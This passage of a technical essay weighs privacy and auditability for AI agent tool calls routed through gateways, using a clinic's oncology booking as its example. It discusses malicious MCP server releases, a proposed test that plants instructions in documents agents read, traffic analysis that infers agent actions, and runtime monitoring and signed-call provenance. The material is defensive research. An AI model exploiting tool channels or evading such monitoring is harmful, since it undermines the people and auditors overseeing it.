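Provenance is also useful after an attack. The public log still holds the build record for the malicious dforge-mcp release, which names the attacker's commit, so investigators know which change to examine. CloudSEK could tell users to look for version 0.2.21 in the files that record their installed packages. A gateway company with a list of approved releases could withdraw that version for all its customers without reading their tool calls.

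Germline execution can also provide evidence of misbehaviour. If copies of a tool send different requests depending on data that the destination isn't allowed to see, the broker can rerun the tool and produce a record tied to the hash of that release. Anyone with the release and the documents can repeat the test. However, the test doesn't work for remote tools, and it can show only that the release breaks the rules, not who wrote the hidden code.

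Blaming the right person is harder. The dforge-mcp record leads to a legitimate maintainer's account, and CloudSEK couldn't establish how the attacker had got into it. Being identifiable doesn't always deter people either. The developer of postmark-mcp, for example, used his real name. The speed of revocation also depends on how quickly someone discovers the problem and how quickly systems carry out the revocation. CloudSEK published its report 11 days after the attack on dforge-mcp, and by then neither the maintainer nor the main vulnerability databases had issued a warning.

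On this evidence, some tools should be refused because of their source, but an acceptable source is only a weak reason to trust a tool. A blind gateway can refuse tools by source, but the clinic or the hospital group then has to check how the remaining tools behave.

### How to measure the value of provenance

The experiments by Aun and colleagues and by Iyer and Babu show which attacks a signature can't stop, but not how often those attacks happen. To judge how much protection it loses by using a blind gateway, the clinic would want to know what share of harmful tool calls in real use involve a tool that a provenance check would have refused. Reading calls adds little if that share is 90%, but if it is 10%, the clinic needs strong checks on behaviour somewhere.

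A randomised trial would be the most direct way to measure the effect of provenance checks, but serious incidents are probably too rare for one to be practical. Suppose one approved server in a thousand turned malicious each year, and provenance checks halved that rate. A one-year trial would need about 47,000 servers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The large census of MCP servers mentioned earlier covered only 21,643.

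A study of past releases would be more practical. Researchers could collect every confirmed malicious release of an MCP server over two or three years, along with a sample of harmless releases of similar age and popularity. For each one, they would work out whether a provenance check would have blocked it on the day of release, using only the keys and build records available then. They should report how many malicious and how many harmless releases the check would have blocked, and how many people installed the malicious ones it would have passed. They should also count impostors, stolen accounts, hijacked release processes and dishonest publishers separately, because the checks perform so differently against each.

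A simple comparison of signed and unsigned packages would be misleading, because publishers who sign their releases may be more careful in other ways. It would be better to compare the same publishers before and after they started signing. Attackers also adapt, so a check that stops most attacks while few projects use it may stop fewer once it is common.

Package records can't show how often someone manipulates an agent into misusing genuine tools. To study this, organisations could have a test team plant harmless instructions in documents that their agents read. They could randomly assign some agents to a gateway that reads calls and others to a blind gateway with checks on the host. The planted attacks would be frequent enough to count, and the comparison would show whether checks on the host stop as many unwanted calls as a gateway that reads everything.

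## What a hidden call still reveals, and what auditors need to see

Suppose the clinic encrypts the whole call so that only the hospital group's server can read it, and finds another way to prove to the gateway company that the tool is approved. The company can no longer see `schedule_oncology_visit` or patient number 48213. But it still relays the messages, so it can learn something from their destinations, lengths and timing.

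But if the clinic hid its calls from everyone, nobody investigating a wrong booking could show which tool ran or what the agent sent to it.

### What the gateway can still see

The server's address can reveal the most. If the hospital group takes oncology bookings at `oncology.hospital.example` and that server offers only one tool, encrypting the tool's name hides almost nothing. Moving the tool to a server shared with forty other tools would help a good deal, but only the hospital group can do that. The clinic could also route the call through two companies, so that the first knows the caller and the second knows the server. The second company could then check the server's credentials without knowing which clinic was calling. This works only if the two companies don't compare records.

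A credential that belongs to a single tool is as revealing as the tool's name. TLS 1.3 encrypts the server's certificate, so a gateway that only relays traffic doesn't see it, but the company may receive keys and signatures in other ways. Suppose the hospital group signs each tool's definition with a separate key, and the clinic's host forwards the key's identifier as evidence. The company can identify the tool by looking up that identifier in the group's tool list. It can do the same if each tool has its own key for encrypting arguments and the message includes the key's identifier. Using one key for all the tools avoids this, but then the group can't withdraw a single tool by revoking its key.

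Encryption also roughly preserves a message's length. Without spaces or metadata, the body of the oncology booking is 149 bytes long. The same booking through `schedule_flu_jab` would take 142 bytes, because the name is seven characters shorter. The header that repeats the tool's name roughly doubles the difference. The host can pad every request to 1,024 bytes, but the server has to pad its replies too, or an oncology confirmation with two pages of instructions will stand out.

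Response times can also distinguish tools. A booking that checks an oncologist's calendar and a pharmacy system may take two seconds, while a flu jab booking may take a fifth of a second. Patterns over several weeks are less useful to the company now that its log has no patient numbers. Six oncology bookings three weeks apart look like chemotherapy only to someone who knows they are for the same patient, and the clinic's encrypted traffic mixes all its patients together. A very small clinic gets less protection from this mixing.

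The order of calls is harder to disguise. Suppose the agent arranges a ride home for oncology patients but not for people having flu jabs. An observer who sees a message to the booking server followed by one to the patient-transport firm could then guess that the appointment is serious, even if every message has the same length. To hide this pattern, the host would have to delay some calls or send dummy ones, such as regular requests for opening hours.

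### Measurements on agent traffic

No published study appears to have identified the called tool from encrypted MCP traffic. The nearest studies try to recognise agents, tasks or kinds of action from the size, direction and timing of packets. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of all the network traffic of machines running agents, including Claude Code. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded traffic between teams of agents and their language model. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a system called AgentPrint, uses recorded traffic between a user's browser and 50 popular custom agents on ChatGPT.

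| Study | Classifier | What it had to identify | Accuracy | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Eight neural networks designed to recognise websites | One of 47 kinds of action | 35.5–46.2% | 25%, by always answering "search" |
| Pouryousef and colleagues | Random forest, which combines many decision trees | One of 10 kinds of task | 85.3–86.0% | 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues (AgentPrint) | Convolutional neural network | One of 50 agents | 86.7% | About 2% |

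Li and colleagues' study is the closest to tool calls, because its kinds of action include searching the web, fetching a page and writing code. The classifiers did best on common actions. The ten most common kinds made up 72% of the test but at least 91% of each classifier's correct answers. The classifiers also confused similar actions, for example labelling 37 of 204 page fetches as searches. Two bookings on the same server are probably more alike than a search and a page fetch, so the clinic's bookings may be harder to tell apart.

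However, the gateway company would have advantages that these classifiers lacked. It can see the network addresses, which Li and colleagues hid from the classifiers, and it would have to choose among only the few tools on one server. It also doesn't need to see the agent's conversation with its language model. When Li and colleagues removed that traffic, the classifiers still picked the agent's scenario correctly from five broad options 39.2% to 62.7% of the time. Always picking the most common scenario would be right about a third of the time.

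Pouryousef and colleagues' results suggest that padding alone wouldn't be enough to hide the task. When they removed every measurement of size and left the classifier with features such as timing and the pattern of requests and replies, it still identified the task 54.0% of the time with one way of organising the agents and 58.7% with another. But they didn't test real padding, since they removed measurements from the classifier and left the messages unchanged. They also ran the agents and the model on their own server, where timings are cleaner than on the internet. A classifier trained on one way of organising the agents was right only 52% of the time when tested on the other, compared with 83% when it was tested on the same one.

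AgentPrint shows what an observer might learn over a longer period. Zhang and colleagues used a list of each person's favourite agents to guess which of 12 occupational groups the person belonged to. For 49 real participants, the right group was among the top three guesses 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The participants reported their own preferences, so this part of the study didn't depend on intercepted traffic. The system could also distinguish calls to outside services from other behaviour, such as producing images. For recognising five kinds of behaviour, the researchers report an overall score of 0.924 out of 1 in the main text but 0.889 in the appendix.

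The clearest tests of defences concern chatbots. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) inferred the topics of users' prompts from the encrypted replies of 28 language models. They tried three defences, which were adding random padding, sending several pieces of text at once and injecting extra packets. Each weakened the attack, but none stopped it. The attack relies on a chatbot sending its reply a few words at a time. A booking server normally sends its confirmation in one piece, so an observer can infer much less from it.

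*Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) points out that traffic analysis requires a position on the network path and a trained classifier for each agent and provider, and that it gives only a probable answer that doesn't identify the user. The gateway company already has that position and knows which clinic is calling. It would still need training examples, which it could produce by calling the hospital group's tools itself if the group gave it an account.

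Li and colleagues collected their data to detect misuse from the same patterns, without reading any calls. In their test on 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, all 13 methods classified more than 90% of the runs correctly, but labelling every run harmless would also have scored 90.4%. Seven of the methods missed more than half of the malicious runs. Four methods detected nearly every attack on a website but none of the runs in which an agent wrote malicious code. A gateway might similarly detect forty requests in two minutes, but an auditor would need a record of the calls to tell that they were cancellations.

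### What attestation can give away

The clinic may also reveal information when it proves that its own systems are trustworthy. A gateway company could refuse to relay calls until the clinic proved, through remote attestation, that nobody had tampered with its host's software. This is reasonable security, but the evidence can contain much more than the company needs.

Ounsworth and Tschofenig (2026), in *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS*, deal with this problem. Their individual Internet-Draft, from May 2026, extends the attestation roles of RFC 9334 to cases in which the verifier or the relying party misuses the process to extract information. They identify four kinds of sensitive detail:

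- identity-related information, such as a user's name, which points to a person
- identifiers, such as a serial number or a permanent public key, which point to one machine
- fingerprints, which are combinations of ordinary details, such as the installed programs and attached devices, that together single out a machine
- vendor information, which reveals who made a device and which model it is.

A service could use vendor information to shut out competitors' products or older devices that work well. Identifiers and fingerprints matter more to the clinic. If only the oncology desk's computer has a chemotherapy-planning program, the company can identify that desk from a list of installed software. A permanent key lets the company link the desk's calls for years. It could do both even if the calls were encrypted.

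Ounsworth and Tschofenig want each machine to keep a list of the verifiers it trusts and the kinds of information each may request. The machine must encrypt sensitive evidence for the chosen verifier, especially in the "background check" arrangement, where the relying party carries the evidence to the verifier and could otherwise read it. The verifier should then tell the relying party as little as possible, such as "baseline satisfied" instead of a list of software versions. The result should work only for its intended recipient, and any identifier in it should be short-lived or different for each recipient.

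The clinic could follow this advice by running its own verifier and giving the gateway company only a signed pass. The verifier would still see the details, because it needs them to check the evidence. Ounsworth and Tschofenig also warn that even a minimal result can identify a machine through the result's issuer, time of issue or validity period. If each desk's pass always expired at a different minute past the hour, the company could tell the desks apart without serial numbers.

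### Who needs to see the call

The hospital group has to read the call to make the booking. *IntentMiner* (2025) considers a tool server that handles requests correctly but also analyzes them. In one example, a tool that recommends heart-healthy food receives the user's blood pressure, cholesterol and blood sugar levels, so the server's operator learns about the user's health. Hiding the call from the gateway doesn't prevent this. The clinic's only protection is to choose its tool servers carefully and send them no more than the tool needs.

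Investigators may need to see the call too. Suppose patient 48213 arrives on 12 November and the hospital has no booking. An investigator would want to know whether the agent called the right tool, what date it sent and what the server replied. Without records, the clinic and the hospital group could blame each other.

Some laws require records. Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, "High-risk AI systems shall technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The system's provider, usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market, is responsible for meeting this requirement. Under other articles, the provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

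This applies only to high-risk systems, once the Act's rules for them take effect. A system that decides which emergency patients to treat first is high-risk, but an agent that only books appointments probably isn't.

Article 12 doesn't mention tool calls or require a general record of every tool's name and arguments, although its minimum list for remote biometric identification includes the input data behind a match. It also doesn't require signatures, or that an outside gateway hold or read the logs. A clinic with a high-risk agent could therefore try to comply with Article 12 using logs that the gateway company can't read. Other laws, such as those on medical records, may require more.

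### Records that an auditor can open

One proposal is to keep a signed receipt with hashes in place of the call's contents. xkumakichi (2026), in *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, sets out a format for this in an individual Internet-Draft. The clinic's receipt would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "agentDid": "did:web:agent.clinic.example",
  "callerDid": "did:web:clinic.example",
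  "toolName": "schedule_oncology_visit",
  "taskHash": "<hash of the arguments>",
  "resultHash": "<hash of the reply>",
  "success": true,
  "latencyMs": 412,
  "failureType": "",
  "timestamp": "2026-10-07T09:12:00.000Z",
  "signature": "<the agent's signature>",
  "callerSignature": "<the clinic's signature>"
}
```

During an investigation, the clinic gives the auditor the original arguments. The auditor hashes them and compares the result with `taskHash`. If somebody has changed the date since the call, the hashes won't match.

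The receipt isn't safe to leave with the gateway company, because it contains the tool's name in plain text. xkumakichi also warns that hashing doesn't make guessable values private, and a computer could quickly guess a patient number and a date. Adding a secret random number to each hash would fix this, but the receipt format has no field for one. The clinic could replace the tool's name with a code, since that field's format is open, but the code has to stay the same from call to call, so the company could still count how often the clinic used the tool.

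The signatures also prove less than they seem to, because both come from the clinic's side. xkumakichi points out that two signatures from the same operator don't amount to two independent observers. The hospital group signs nothing, so the receipt wouldn't settle the dispute about the missing booking.

An encrypted log could preserve the whole call while keeping it from the gateway company. It might work like this:

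1. For each call, the clinic's host creates a new random key *k* and uses it to encrypt the tool's name, the arguments and the reply.
2. The host picks a random value *a* of the same length and computes *b* = *k* ⊕ *a*. The symbol ⊕ means comparing the two values bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ.
3. It encrypts *a* for the clinic's privacy officer and *b* for an outside auditor, stores both with the log entry, and erases *k*.
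4. If there is an investigation, the officer and the auditor decrypt their values for the relevant entries and compute *a* ⊕ *b*, which gives back *k*.

Neither value alone reveals anything about *k*, so the officer and the auditor have to agree before anyone can read an entry. The gateway company could store the log without being able to read it. One patient's entries are hard to remove from the hash-chained logs described earlier, but if the clinic permanently destroys every copy of *a* for those entries, nobody can read them and the chain stays intact.

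The design needs only standard encryption, though it is unclear whether any tool gateway offers it. Its main weakness is that a compromised host can encrypt a false entry. Nobody would notice until someone decrypted the entry and compared it with the hospital group's own records.

Selective disclosure suits routine inspections better, where an inspector might need to know which tools the agent used but not who the patients were. The hospital group's server would write a record of the booking and hash each field with its own secret random number. It would sign the list of hashes and send the clinic the signed list, the fields and the random numbers. To reveal only the tool's name, the clinic would show the inspector the signed list, the name and that field's random number. The inspector could recompute that one hash and check the signature without learning the patient's number.

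SD-JWT, an existing standard, works this way, and Ounsworth and Tschofenig recommend considering it for attestation results. Using it for tool calls would be new and would need the hospital group's cooperation. The inspector could still learn something from who signed a record and when, and might pressure the clinic to reveal more fields than necessary. The clinic could also leave out an embarrassing record, but numbering the records in order would let the inspector see that one was missing.

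### Signing a call is easier than proving its origin

An auditor may also want to know whether a language model requested the call or someone at the clinic wrote the log entry afterwards. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of twenty ways to monitor and control AI systems while they run. It gives signing tool calls its top rating, "currently deployable", because two of the four providers in the study already have a commercial version.

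Anthropic signs the blocks of reasoning that Claude writes before acting. Google attaches signatures to Gemini 3's reasoning and tool requests, and the next request to Gemini 3 Pro fails if a required signature is missing. These signatures let the provider confirm that a model's earlier output has come back unaltered.

They don't let the clinic's auditor confirm the same thing independently. Ansari treats provenance that outsiders can verify as a stronger, not yet deployed form of the technology. Here, "provenance" means which model issued a call and with what arguments, not who published the tool. The top rating reflects whether the basic technology is in commercial use, not whether the whole system would satisfy an investigator. The rating is also less certain because a second rater placed this item one step lower.

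Even a signature that anyone could check would prove only which call the model generated. The clinic's host could have changed 12 November to 13 November before sending the call, or the hospital group's server could have failed to save the booking. An investigator would also need a record from the hospital group of the request it received and the reply it sent. The clinic could keep a signed copy of that record without showing it to the gateway company.
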